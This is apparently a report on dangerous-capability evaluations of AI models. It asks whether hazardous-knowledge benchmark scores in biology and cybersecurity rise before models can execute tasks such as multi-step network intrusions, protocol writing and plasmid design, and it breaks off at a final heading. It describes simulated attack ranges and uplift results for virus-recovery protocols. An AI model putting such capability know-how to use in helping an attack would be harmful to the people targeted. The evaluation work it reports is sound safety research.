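# Do Hazardous-Knowledge Scores Rise Before AI Systems Can Carry Out Biology and Cyber Tasks?

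## What the knowledge tests and the execution tests measure

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about virology and computer hacking. With the right software, they can also run commands on a computer and design laboratory procedures. Developers and government institutes therefore test whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon, and whether they could break into computer systems or help someone else do so. Some of these tests measure what a model knows about dangerous subjects, and others measure whether it can carry out the tasks involved.

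Knowledge tests are cheap to run. A program asks a model a few thousand questions, compares the answers with a key and reports a percentage. Execution tests are more expensive because they need simulated networks, tools for the model to use, large computing budgets or, in biology, people working in a laboratory. If knowledge scores rose first, and by a steady interval, the cheap tests would give early warning of results on the expensive ones. Checking whether they did requires the dates when models reached expert level on the questions and when they began to succeed at the tasks.

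The tests fall into four kinds, listed here from the least like the real task to the most.

1. Knowledge questions cover dangerous or dual-use subject matter ("dual-use" means useful for both legitimate and harmful ends). The share that a model answers correctly is its hazardous-knowledge score.
2. Troubleshooting tests describe a failing experiment, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next.
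3. Agentic tasks give the model tools to use over many steps, and the score depends on the result.
4. End-to-end intrusions and physical laboratory work come closest to the real thing. In an end-to-end intrusion the model carries an attack on a simulated network from first access to the final goal. In a wet-lab trial, people do physical laboratory work with or without a model's help.

### The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy

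*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Each question has four options. In the version documented on Inspect Evals' *WMDP* page, the model answers with a single letter, and its score is the percentage of questions it gets right.

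Blind guessing earns 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, so 25% is effectively zero. If a model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses at the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 70% then corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers, and a score of 40% to knowing 20%. The formula ignores the half-informed guesses that real models also make, but it shows roughly how little knowledge a score in the thirties reflects.

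The question writers worked from threat models, which describe how an attacker would proceed and where an AI model could help. The biology threat model runs from conceiving a threat, through a loop of designing, building, testing and learning, to release. The chemistry one runs from obtaining materials to deployment. The cybersecurity one has four stages: reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), weaponization and vulnerability discovery (finding a flaw and writing a program to exploit it), exploitation, and post-exploitation (keeping control of the machine undetected). The questions cover the stages unevenly. In the first version, 1,455 of the 2,225 cyber questions, about two thirds, concerned weaponization and vulnerability discovery, and only 21 concerned reconnaissance. Many of those 1,455 require the model to read program code or captured network traffic, so the cyber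 questions involve more reasoning than the word "knowledge" suggests.

A public test of dangerous knowledge could spread that knowledge, so Li and colleagues built WMDP from questions on precursors, neighbours and components of the information that worried them, rather than on the information itself. They dropped questions that domain experts flagged as sensitive. Two further experts cross-checked every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped assess the set against US export-control rules.

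The word "proxy" in the name is therefore literal. The team removed 122 sensitive biology questions and kept them as a private set. Two openly available models scored about the same on this set as on the public biology questions, both before and after the team stripped hazardous knowledge out of the models. This is decent evidence, though from only two models, that the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive ones. It has no bearing on whether either set is a good proxy for the ability to carry out tasks.

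WMDP has been published in two sizes. The Center for AI Safety's launch announcement for *The WMDP Benchmark* listed 4,157 questions: 1,520 in biology, 2,225 in cybersecurity and 412 in chemistry. The peer-reviewed version of *The WMDP Benchmark* and the released set that people run today have 3,668, with 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Li and colleagues first reported a score of 45.8% for the open model Yi-34B on the cyber questions, and later 49.7%. A gap of a few points between two publications may come from the question set or the testing software rather than the models.

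Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. They treat knowledge as necessary but not sufficient, so a low score supports a firmer conclusion, which is that the model probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker.

A low score indicates missing knowledge only if the model was really answering the questions. As Li and colleagues point out, a model can refuse, or can hold more knowledge than its answers reveal. Many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that the models had probably seen in training, so a high score may reflect memorised sentences rather than an understanding of the underlying biology.

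Outside readers have been harsher about the content. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined the biology evaluations of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. WMDP was one of the three tests the companies reported most often, and Ho and Berg thought many of its items resembled a science quiz more than laboratory work. Li and colleagues had expected a related objection, that an attacker's real obstacle is getting materials and equipment. They replied that automation and outsourcing may reduce that obstacle, that some kinds of knowledge help a person get around it, and that knowledge of worse threats raises the expected harm even where the obstacle remains. These are fair reasons to care about knowledge, but they don't make a knowledge score a measure of ability.

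### Troubleshooting tests

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure tacit knowledge, which virologists learn at the bench and seldom write down. Each question presents a problem with a complex virology procedure, often with an image. The writers wanted the problems to be relevant to practical work and the answers to be impossible to find on the internet. The questions do seem hard, since Ho and Berg quote an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists who had internet access and were answering questions in their own sub-areas.

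The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a newer language model, counts 279 questions in the full test, 172 of which require images. A model tested on text alone therefore faces fewer than half of the questions, and the expert score on that text-only part is 21.1%. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the Beam report classes it as a measure of risk-relevant virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from end to end.

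ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench (Language Agent Biology Benchmark), which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024 to find out whether models could be useful assistants in ordinary biology research. According to *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the question writer introduces an error into a laboratory protocol, and the model has to troubleshoot it by choosing among several options. The questions cover general laboratory biology, so a ProtocolQA score is not a hazardous-knowledge score. Biosecurity assessments include it because the same bench skills are used in both harmless and harmful work.

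Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about risk than either WMDP or LAB-Bench. They object that nobody knows how closely ProtocolQA's planted errors resemble the mistakes people make in practice, and that an attacker could look up the correct protocol anyway. *K-Bench* (2026) describes a later test, BenchBench-Protocol from the company Benchling, that addresses the first objection. Its items come from real edits that scientists made to published protocols. Its grading is messier because it uses weighted criteria instead of a clean answer key.

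The way a question is asked can also account for much of the difference between a high score and a middling one. Laurent and colleagues, who also wrote the original LAB-Bench, concede that they chose multiple choice because it made grading easier. In the successor to ProtocolQA, the protocols are longer, and the model is told of a failure and must name in its own words the one error that would explain it. Across the kinds of task that the old and new suites share, accuracy dropped by 26% to 46%, depending on the model and the task.

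A troubleshooting test is still a question-and-answer test, even when its content is practical. Someone else has already noticed that the experiment failed and decided which facts matter, and the model only has to answer. A person at a bench has to notice the failure, work out what matters, try a remedy, and try another if the first makes things worse, and they may never have done the procedure before. Writers who count the Virology Capabilities Test as an execution test because it is about practice are therefore comparing one set of questions with another.

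### Tasks in which the model acts

Most agentic tasks in biology are design work done on a computer. In one task from Laurent and colleagues, the model plans a complete molecular cloning procedure, a routine operation that joins pieces of DNA into a new construct. The model selects or designs the DNA and enzymes and lists every step in a format that software can read. A program then simulates the procedure to check whether it would work. The older LAB-Bench version had multiple-choice questions about one narrow aspect of such a plan. Laurent and colleagues ran their suite, which involves no laboratory work, on models alone and on models with web search and the ability to run code. Only the runs with tools are fully agentic.

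In cybersecurity, the standard agentic task is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a self-contained hacking exercise long used for teaching and competition. To solve one, a participant must recover a secret string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 CTFs from four recent competitions, in categories that include cryptography, web security, reverse engineering and forensics.

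The model receives a description of the goal and some starting files in a Linux environment with the usual tools. It issues a command, reads the output, updates its notes and repeats until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. It scores 1 for the correct flag and 0 for anything else. Zhang and colleagues also split the challenges into subtasks, which ask about intermediate steps, so that a model can earn partial credit. Doing the subtasks in order guides the model, so a success with them is a weaker result than an unguided one.

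Cybench measures a task's difficulty by its first solve time, the time the first human team in the competition took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The measure is objective, but it reflects the fastest of many competing teams rather than a typical professional.

A CTF usually tests one skill in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the attacker has to chain many steps across several machines, so an early failure blocks every later step. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the goal as extracting sensitive data from a protected internal database. The 32 steps form nine milestones, and a single attempt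 may use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The institute's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

Evaluators report range results in two ways, as the average number of steps completed and as the number of attempts that reach the end. Only the second counts end-to-end intrusions, and the first can overstate a model's progress. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's paper on the two ranges, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the full range (43%). The 14-hour figure is also uncertain, since the institute estimated 20 hours for the same range in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview.

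Completing a range is also easier than carrying out a real intrusion of the same length. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the AI Security Institute describes its ranges as small, undefended networks where the attacker already has initial access. No defender responds, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Success therefore shows that a model can complete a long attack on a weak target.

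Physical laboratory work has no such simulated substitute. Ho and Berg stress that it requires a well-equipped laboratory and tacit manual skill, which people acquire by repetition and no written test captures. They suspect that sceptics overrate the importance of tacit skill, but conclude that settling the matter will probably require physical trials. In such a trial, people do the work and the model advises them, so the result depends on how well they question the model and whether they believe its answers. In a cyber range, the model acts alone. The highest-level execution tests in the two fields therefore measure different things: what a model does in cybersecurity, and what people do with a model's help in biology.

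### Expert baselines, saturation and lead time

An expert baseline is the score of qualified humans on the same test, such as the 22.1% mentioned above for the Virology Capabilities Test. Cyber tasks more often come with a human completion time than a human score. The AI Security Institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its suite of self-contained challenges and used expert estimates for the rest. These times indicate how hard a task is, but not how often a professional would fail at it, so "expert level" on a CTF suite usually refers to the difficulty of the tasks rather than a score that human experts achieved.

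A test is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. This has happened with the institute's own suite. Unless the institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate how long a task they can complete. A model can pass the expert baseline without saturating a test. If experts score 22%, for example, a model can score well above them and still get most of the questions wrong.

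The crossing date is the date on which the best model first passes a stated mark on a test, such as the expert baseline. Lead time is then a subtraction:

lead time = crossing date on the execution test − crossing date on the knowledge test

In an invented example, experts score 60% on a knowledge test, and the first model to beat them appears in March 2024. The threshold on the execution test is solving half of a set of CTFs, and the first model to reach it appears in January 2025, so the lead time is ten months. If a model had solved half the CTFs in December 2023, the lead time would be minus three months, because execution would have come first.

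The measured lead time between passing the knowledge test and passing the execution test depends on the pass mark chosen for each. If the mark on the invented knowledge test were 90% instead of the expert baseline, and no model passed it until October 2024, the same models would show a lead of three months instead of ten. Any quoted lead time therefore needs to include the names of both tests and their pass marks.

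Often only one of the two crossings has a known date. If no model has yet passed the execution mark, the lead time is at least as long as the time since the knowledge crossing, and this minimum grows every month. If the best model already beats the experts on the day a knowledge test comes out, the true crossing happened at some unknown earlier date, so the calculated lead time is again a minimum.

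## Why knowledge might come first, and what makes a gap look longer or shorter

Answering a question mostly requires knowing the relevant facts, while carrying out a task also requires planning, using tools correctly and recovering from mistakes. If the question and the task draw on the same facts, a model should succeed on the question first. Li and colleagues relied on this reasoning when they called knowledge necessary but not sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, similarly describes AI agents as systems that combine a model's reasoning with planning and memory.

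Needing planning, tool use and recovery from errors as well as knowledge can lower the success rate a lot. Suppose a model has the facts for 90% of tasks and succeeds at each of the other three requirements 70% of the time. If all four are independent, it completes 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 of the tasks, or about 31%, even though its knowledge score would be near the maximum.

Models tend to perform worse as questions get closer to practice. RAND (2026), a US policy research organisation, tested seven AI agents on choosing and operating software tools for biology. According to *Five things (July 2, 2026)* (2026), a blog summary of the study, many of them scored around 80% at naming the right tool for a stated function. Accuracy fell for all of them when the same question came up inside a realistic workflow. *BioEVAL* (2026), a multiple-choice test of PhD-level bioengineering, found that most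 models did worse on experimental questions than on conceptual ones. Both results suggest that the practical versions are harder, but because each was measured at a single point in time, they can't show how many months later models master them.

The argument also applies only to a particular task and the facts it requires. A hazardous-knowledge test samples facts from a whole field, so a model might complete an easy task while getting most of the hard questions wrong. Many questions about obscure software flaws, for example, are probably harder than Cybench's two-minute challenge. An agent with web search can also look up facts it could not recall in a closed-book test.

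The rival view is that knowledge and execution are separate abilities that developers build in different ways. A model picks up most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then train it further by letting it attempt tasks, such as fixing software, and rewarding the attempts that succeed. A developer who puts more effort into this later training could raise a model's execution scores while barely changing its knowledge scores, so the two would not have to rise in a fixed order.

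*AssayBench* (2026), a test of predicting the results of cell experiments, cites research suggesting that procedural skill can be compressed but rare facts can't. If that's right, a small model could become good at procedures without holding many rare facts. *AssayBench* found that small models from the open Qwen family improved from one generation to the next, which fits this idea. But it acknowledges that the newer models may instead have memorised more, or trained on data that covered the experiments better.

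### A formula for the lead time

Item response theory is a statistical method that psychologists developed for human exams. It places test takers and test items on one scale, so that a researcher can compare the ability of a model directly with the difficulty of a question or task. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a model succeeds on an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a slope of 1, it is 73% for a model one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. In the simpler Rasch model, all items share one slope, so performance depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty (*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, 2026).

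The same models can look closer together or further apart depending on whether they are compared by percentage or by estimated ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that plain accuracy gives every item equal weight, whatever its difficulty or slope. Equal changes in percentage points also correspond to different changes in ability. On BioEVAL, the best model scored 90%, and a much smaller open model, GPT-oss-20B, scored 85%. If all the questions were equally difficult with a slope of 1, and no model guessed, those five points would correspond to 0.46 units of ability, while the five points between 50% and 55% would correspond to only 0.20.

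To get a lead time, suppose that the ability of the best model grows by r units a year, and that the same ability drives both knowledge and execution. Leave guessing aside for now. The best model reaches 50% on the knowledge test when its ability equals b_knowledge, and 50% on the execution test when its ability equals b_execution. The time between the two is the distance divided by the speed:

lead time = (b_execution − b_knowledge) / r

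The lead does not depend on the starting ability or the slopes. If execution is 3 units harder than knowledge, the lead is 18 months when ability grows by 2 units a year and 9 months when it grows by 4. The same gap in ability therefore produces a shorter lead when progress is faster. If growth doubles from 2 to 4 units a year one year after the knowledge crossing, models have covered 2 of the 3 units by then and cover the last one in three months, so the lead is 15 months. Anyone who planned around an 18-month lead measured in an earlier round would be three months late.

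The rates in this example are plausible. When OpenAI introduced its FrontierScience test, it reported that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Corrected for guessing, those scores correspond to knowing about 19% and 89% of the answers. If every question had the same difficulty and a slope of 1, ability rose by 3.6 units, or 1.8 a year. But questions on real tests vary in difficulty, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) emphasises, and the same rise in score then requires a larger rise in ability. So 1.8 is probably low for GPQA, and it may not apply to hazardous subjects.

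If knowledge and execution are separate abilities, each has its own growth rate and the simple formula fails. Suppose the knowledge mark is 2 units away and the execution mark is 4. If both abilities grow by 2 units a year, models reach the knowledge mark a year before the execution mark. If developers find a way to raise execution by 5 units a year instead, models reach the execution mark in less than ten months, about two months before the knowledge mark, even though the difficulty of the tests hasn't changed.

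*Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) found that models ranked differently on the biology part of MMLU-Pro, which tests textbook knowledge, than on DBench-Bio, which tests deriving new biological findings. If a single ability drove all scores, models would rank in roughly the same order on every test. Models also differ systematically in which test items favour them, so *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term to the Rasch model for how well a particular item suits a particular model.

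Tests with correlated scores can also measure different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found three pairs whose scores correlated at between 0.50 and 0.57, although the answers to individual items pointed to separate abilities. One pair was a test of when models refuse requests and a law school admission test. A single test can also measure more than one ability. The research institute Ai2 gives the example of WildJailbreak, where harmful prompts mostly measure safety and harmless ones mostly measure reasoning. The same may be true of WMDP's cyber questions, since many of them require the model to read code.

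None of this work compares hazardous knowledge with execution, so it doesn't settle the question, but it suggests that a single shared ability is a simplification. Knowledge probably comes first on tasks that depend on specialised facts, but there is little reason to expect the gap to stay the same across model generations.

### Why scores on long tasks stay near zero and then jump

A long task is difficult even when each step is fairly easy. The AI Security Institute's corporate network range, for example, has 32 steps. If a model has the same independent probability of succeeding at each step, its chance of finishing is that probability raised to the 32nd power.

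| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average number of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |

End-to-end scores can therefore stay near zero for a long time while models get steadily better at the individual steps. In the item response model, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 98% takes 2.5 units of ability when the slope is 1. That takes 15 months if ability grows by 2 units a year, or 7.5 months if it grows by 4. The average number of steps completed rises much earlier than the number of finished attacks, so it gives more warning.

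The jump looks even sharper when evaluators run only a few attempts. A model with a 3.4% chance of finishing the task will fail all ten attempts in about 70% of evaluations. An evaluator who sees ten failures therefore can't tell whether the model succeeds at 80% or 90% of steps, though a model that succeeds at 90% is much closer to finishing the task.

Recovering from errors can greatly increase a model's chance of finishing a long task. Suppose a model succeeds at each step of a 32-step task 80% of the time. If it can notice a failure and retry once with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 96%, and its chance of finishing the task rises from 0.08% to 27%. A second retry raises the chance of finishing to 77%. Better elicitation, such as a larger computing budget, can raise end-to-end scores partly by allowing more retries.

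All of these figures assume independence. Item response models make a similar assumption about test items, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that it can be problematic for some AI benchmarks. Results from BioMysteryBench, a test in which models analyse real biological data, give a concrete reason to doubt independence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that Claude Mythos Preview attempted each task five times. On tasks that at least one human expert had solved, it almost always succeeded in all five attempts or in none.

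If steps in an attack behave like that, a rate of about 80% could mean that the model always completes the same 26 of the 32 steps and never completes the other six. It would then never finish, however many times it retried, until a single improvement that covered those six steps raised its chance of finishing from zero to 100%. Failures could also cluster by attempt. If four attempts in five went perfectly and the fifth failed at every step, the model would finish 80% of the time. The chain calculation therefore shows why a jump is likely but does not reliably predict when it will happen.

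### What distorts a measured lead

How people build and score the tests would change the measured lead even if the true lead were fixed. The estimates below assume growth of 2 units a year and a slope of 1, so they are only rough.

Guessing makes the lead look longer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and benchmarks on a single scale much as item response theory does, notes that scores can start above 0%. On a four-option test, a model scores 50% when it knows only a third of the answers. Models reach that score about four months before they know half of the answers. A hacking challenge that requires finding a hidden string leaves almost no room for guessing, so the execution date doesn't move earlier in the same way. Guessing distorts the lead less when the threshold is an expert baseline, because the experts also gained from lucky guesses.

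Faulty questions on the knowledge test have the opposite effect: they make the lead look shorter by delaying the point at which models reach the knowledge mark. If the answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions, a model that knows everything may score only 90%. To score 85%, a model must answer 94% of the sound questions correctly, which takes about six and a half months longer than answering 85% of them correctly. Models might never reach a mark above 90%, and the plateau could be mistaken for a limit of the models.

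Execution tests also have faults, which make the lead look longer. Four questions planned for BioMysteryBench were dropped because of flawed wording. Of the remaining 99, 23 were not solved by any expert, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is unclear whether those 23 have a reachable solution. Researchers can find suspect questions by looking for odd response patterns, such as strong models missing a question that weak ones get right. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes audits that use such patterns to choose questions and then check their content. Measurement faults are common enough to matter. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and found significant and varied shortcomings.

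The choice of mark has the largest effect of all. With execution 3 units harder than knowledge, the same two tests produce these leads:

| Mark on knowledge test | Mark on execution test | Lead at 2 units a year | Lead at 4 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 18 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 90% | 31 months | 16 months |
| 50% | 10% | 5 months | 2 months |
| 90% | 50% | 5 months | 2 months |
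| 90% | 10% | −8 months | −4 months |

The size and even the direction of the gap depend on the thresholds chosen for knowledge and execution. For the same models, knowledge comes more than two years before execution if the thresholds are a middling knowledge score and reliable execution, but execution comes first if they are near-perfect knowledge and the first occasional success at a task. The right thresholds depend on the decision being made. For safety purposes, a 10% success rate on an attack may already matter a great deal.

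Results also depend on the choice of scoring rule. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* reports both the share of life-science tasks on which a model meets a 70% success threshold and an average score for the same answers that includes partial credit. A model that earned 65% of the points on every task would have an average of 65% and a pass rate of zero.

If a test comes out after models can already pass its threshold, the recorded crossing date is too late. This makes the lead of knowledge over execution look too short when the late test measures knowledge, and too long when it measures execution. The problem recurs because developers write many new tests after models have outgrown the old ones. GPQA avoided it because GPT-4 scored 39%, well below the expert baseline of 70%, so the test was already in use when models crossed that baseline.

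Running older models on a newer test can partly fix this problem. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, with ten runs per benchmark, so every model took the same tests under similar conditions. This works only while the older models are still available. AssayBench could compare generations only of open models, because companies had withdrawn access to older commercial ones.

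Leakage happens when public test questions end up in a model's training data. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. His company has an interest in this claim because it builds tests with unpublished questions, but the effect is real. If a model has memorised a fifth of the questions and can answer half of the rest, it scores 60%. It reaches that score about two and a half months earlier than it would have without the leak, which makes the lead of knowledge scores over task ability look longer. Hacking challenges can leak too, since competitors often publish their solutions, and this makes the lead look shorter. WMDP's private set of sensitive biology questions could be used to check for leakage, because a model that had memorised the public questions should do noticeably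 worse on the private ones.

### Which questions still separate the models

Item response theory can also identify items that are no longer useful. An item provides the most information about a model when the model's chance of success, P, is 50%. The information is proportional to P(1 − P), so an item that a model gets right 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much information about that model as one it gets right 50% of the time. Items with steep slopes provide more information than items with shallow ones.

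Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks, including 29 models' answers to WMDP's biology questions. The slopes varied more on WMDP than on any of the other five, so a small number of its questions provide most of the information that distinguishes the models. A change of a few points in the overall score could therefore come mostly from questions that reveal little about ability.

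Spagliardi and colleagues counted a correct answer on WMDP as unsafe, so their finding that no model had a safety score above 95% means only that every model answered at least 5% of the questions correctly. It is not evidence that the best models could still score higher on the test. Twenty-nine models is also a small sample for estimating the properties of more than a thousand questions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples.

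RAND has applied the same approach to dual-use biology more broadly. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, published in August, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined item response theory with a taxonomy for interpreting benchmark tasks to learn what the data can show about what AI can do now that it could not do before. They conclude that many of the tasks are no longer informative, but that some at the frontier still separate models. Recent gains are mainly on difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

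If most of the items are too easy, the average score barely moves while models improve on the difficult ones, and anyone using that average as a warning could mistake a flat line for a pause in progress. However, the pattern is partly arithmetic, because once models answer nearly all the easy items correctly, they can improve only on the difficult ones. Researchers can use item response theory to establish that a task is difficult and that newer models do better on it, but they have to judge separately whether success on that task brings anyone closer to causing harm.

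## Repeated testing in biology, 2023 to 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the clearest record of the order in which biology scores rose. The institute ran every test itself, starting in November 2023, and has covered more than 30 AI systems. Its charts include models released as early as 2022, when scores were well below those of experts, so they show when scores first passed expert level. The questions are private, which makes leakage less likely. The institute doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't check which one first passed expert level on each test.

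### The UK institute's series

The knowledge test has more than 280 open-ended biology questions, with a chemistry set of similar size. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge of the subject. They are not limited to hazardous knowledge, so the scores reflect expert biology in general. People with a doctorate or equivalent professional experience averaged 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set.

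In 2022, models scored 40% below the biology experts. A model first passed the experts at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored 60% above them. These margins must be relative to the experts' score of 38%, because a score 40 percentage points lower would be negative. The best score therefore rose from about 23% in 2022 to about 61% in 2025. The best models still missed nearly two questions in five, so the test can still measure further improvement.

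Some of the same questions involve troubleshooting laboratory work that has gone wrong. Biology experts averaged 44% on this subset. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested did so. The best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts' average, which works out to roughly 83%.

The two crossing dates are not independent, because the full set includes the troubleshooting questions. A model that beat the experts overall while trailing them on troubleshooting must have been further ahead on the remaining questions. Models probably passed the experts on those questions even earlier, so the overlap makes the interval between the dates look shorter. The experts also scored higher on troubleshooting than on the full set, so models had a higher score to beat. A model that scored 40% on both would have passed the experts on the full set but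 not on troubleshooting. The later date for troubleshooting may therefore reflect the experts' skill at it as much as the models' difficulty with it.

Writing a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, takes planning as well as knowledge, but the model doesn't carry out the experiment. The institute set three protocol-writing tasks on dual-use procedures and had language models score the results from 1 to 10. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks at least one essential component and would not work. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. Automated grading of long answers is a weak point of this method, so the institute tested selected protocols in a laboratory and found them feasible.

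The institute also asked people without scientific training to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate in the model group would have been 54%. This result covers only the written protocol, and completing the experiment would take much more.

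The next test added pictures to its questions, which imitate a novice asking for help. Each one describes a problem and includes a photograph of a petri dish or an instrument reading. The institute used three kinds of question, on which experts averaged 42%, 48% and 64%, and repeated each task 20 times per model. Models first outperformed the experts in mid-2025. Until shortly before then, the models' advice was far worse than what a novice could get from a PhD student in a relevant laboratory.

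Only the last test in the series is agentic. The model has web search and bioinformatics software, and it has to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering. It must find the right sequences, retrieve them from databases, join them and write the result to a file. By late 2025, models could retrieve the sequences even when the instructions didn't name them. They still struggled to complete a whole design, for example because they joined the parts in the wrong order.

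### How long the leads were

The UK AI Security Institute gives most of these dates only approximately. In the table below, "the beginning of 2024" means January to March, "mid" means May to August and "late" means October to December. The table gives the shortest and longest intervals that these ranges allow. The last row uses October 2025, the cut-off date for models in the institute's report.

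| Test | First success | Time since models passed experts on open biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Text troubleshooting | Mid-2024 | 2 to 7 months |
| Feasible protocols | Late 2024 | 7 to 11 months |
| Image-based troubleshooting | Mid-2025 | 14 to 19 months |
| End-to-end plasmid design | None by October 2025 | At least 19 months |

The tests closer to practice come later in this order, as the knowledge-first theory predicts. But only the plasmid task tests execution, so the series contains just one lead time in the strict sense, and it is a minimum.

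Pass marks also differ between the tests. Three use expert baselines, protocol writing uses a point on a rubric, and the institute gives no pass mark for plasmid design. A model that completed one plasmid in ten would probably still count as struggling, so a lower pass mark could shorten that lead considerably.

Models surpassed experts at troubleshooting failed experiments on the text test about a year before they did so on the image test. Both tests require only advice, but for the second, models also had to become good enough at interpreting photographs, a skill that developers improve separately from biological knowledge. A change in a problem's format can evidently cause a year's delay, even when the model is answering questions in both cases rather than carrying out tasks.

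### Public question sets

Ho and Berg charted results on eleven public sets of biology and chemistry questions in June 2025. In early 2023, models scored below the expert baseline on most of them. Two years later, the best models scored clearly above the experts and close to perfect on most. The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which models beat the experts but scored far below perfect.

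The chart combines scores from several publications, which used different prompts and settings. Some of the scores on WMDP's biology questions, for example, come from a 2025 RAND study by Dev and colleagues that compared models with experts. The differences in method matter little for the broad picture, because the rise over two years is much larger than any effect they are likely to have. But they make the chart unsuitable for measuring a gap of a few months.

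The public tests also show less of a lag between textbook and practical subjects than the UK series does. By June 2025, WMDP and the more practical LAB-Bench sets that companies report were both largely saturated. All the sets in the chart consist of questions, and nearly all are multiple choice. This shared format may explain why scores in textbook and practical subjects neared their maximum at about the same time. Like Li and colleagues, Ho and Berg draw firmer conclusions from low scores on such tests than from high ones.

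WMDP and LAB-Bench no longer separate the best models, so the virology test is now the most useful one to follow. The most recent score reported by a developer is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, scored 55.78%, compared with 22.1% for the average expert virologist. OpenAI's own reference point is 31%, its estimate of the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

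A score of 56% on this test is more impressive than it would be on WMDP, because each question has four to ten statements and the model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Guessing succeeds one time in 16 on a question with four statements and about one time in 1,000 on a question with ten. The number of questions also varies between publications, even from the same company. OpenAI counted 350 in February 2026 and 322 in September.

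Newer models refuse some of these questions, which complicates every comparison over time. When OpenAI wants an upper limit on what a model can do, it counts refusals as correct answers, which gives Astra a virology score of 63.11%. The effect is larger on a private set of 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, where OpenAI's mark is 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly (63.33%) and refused 16. Counting the refusals as correct raises its score to 90%, and excluding them gives 86% (38 of 44), so Astra is either well below the mark or above it depending on how refusals are scored. Someone who saw only the raw scores could conclude that models had got worse at biology when developers had only trained them to refuse more often.

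### Agents that design DNA and program a robot

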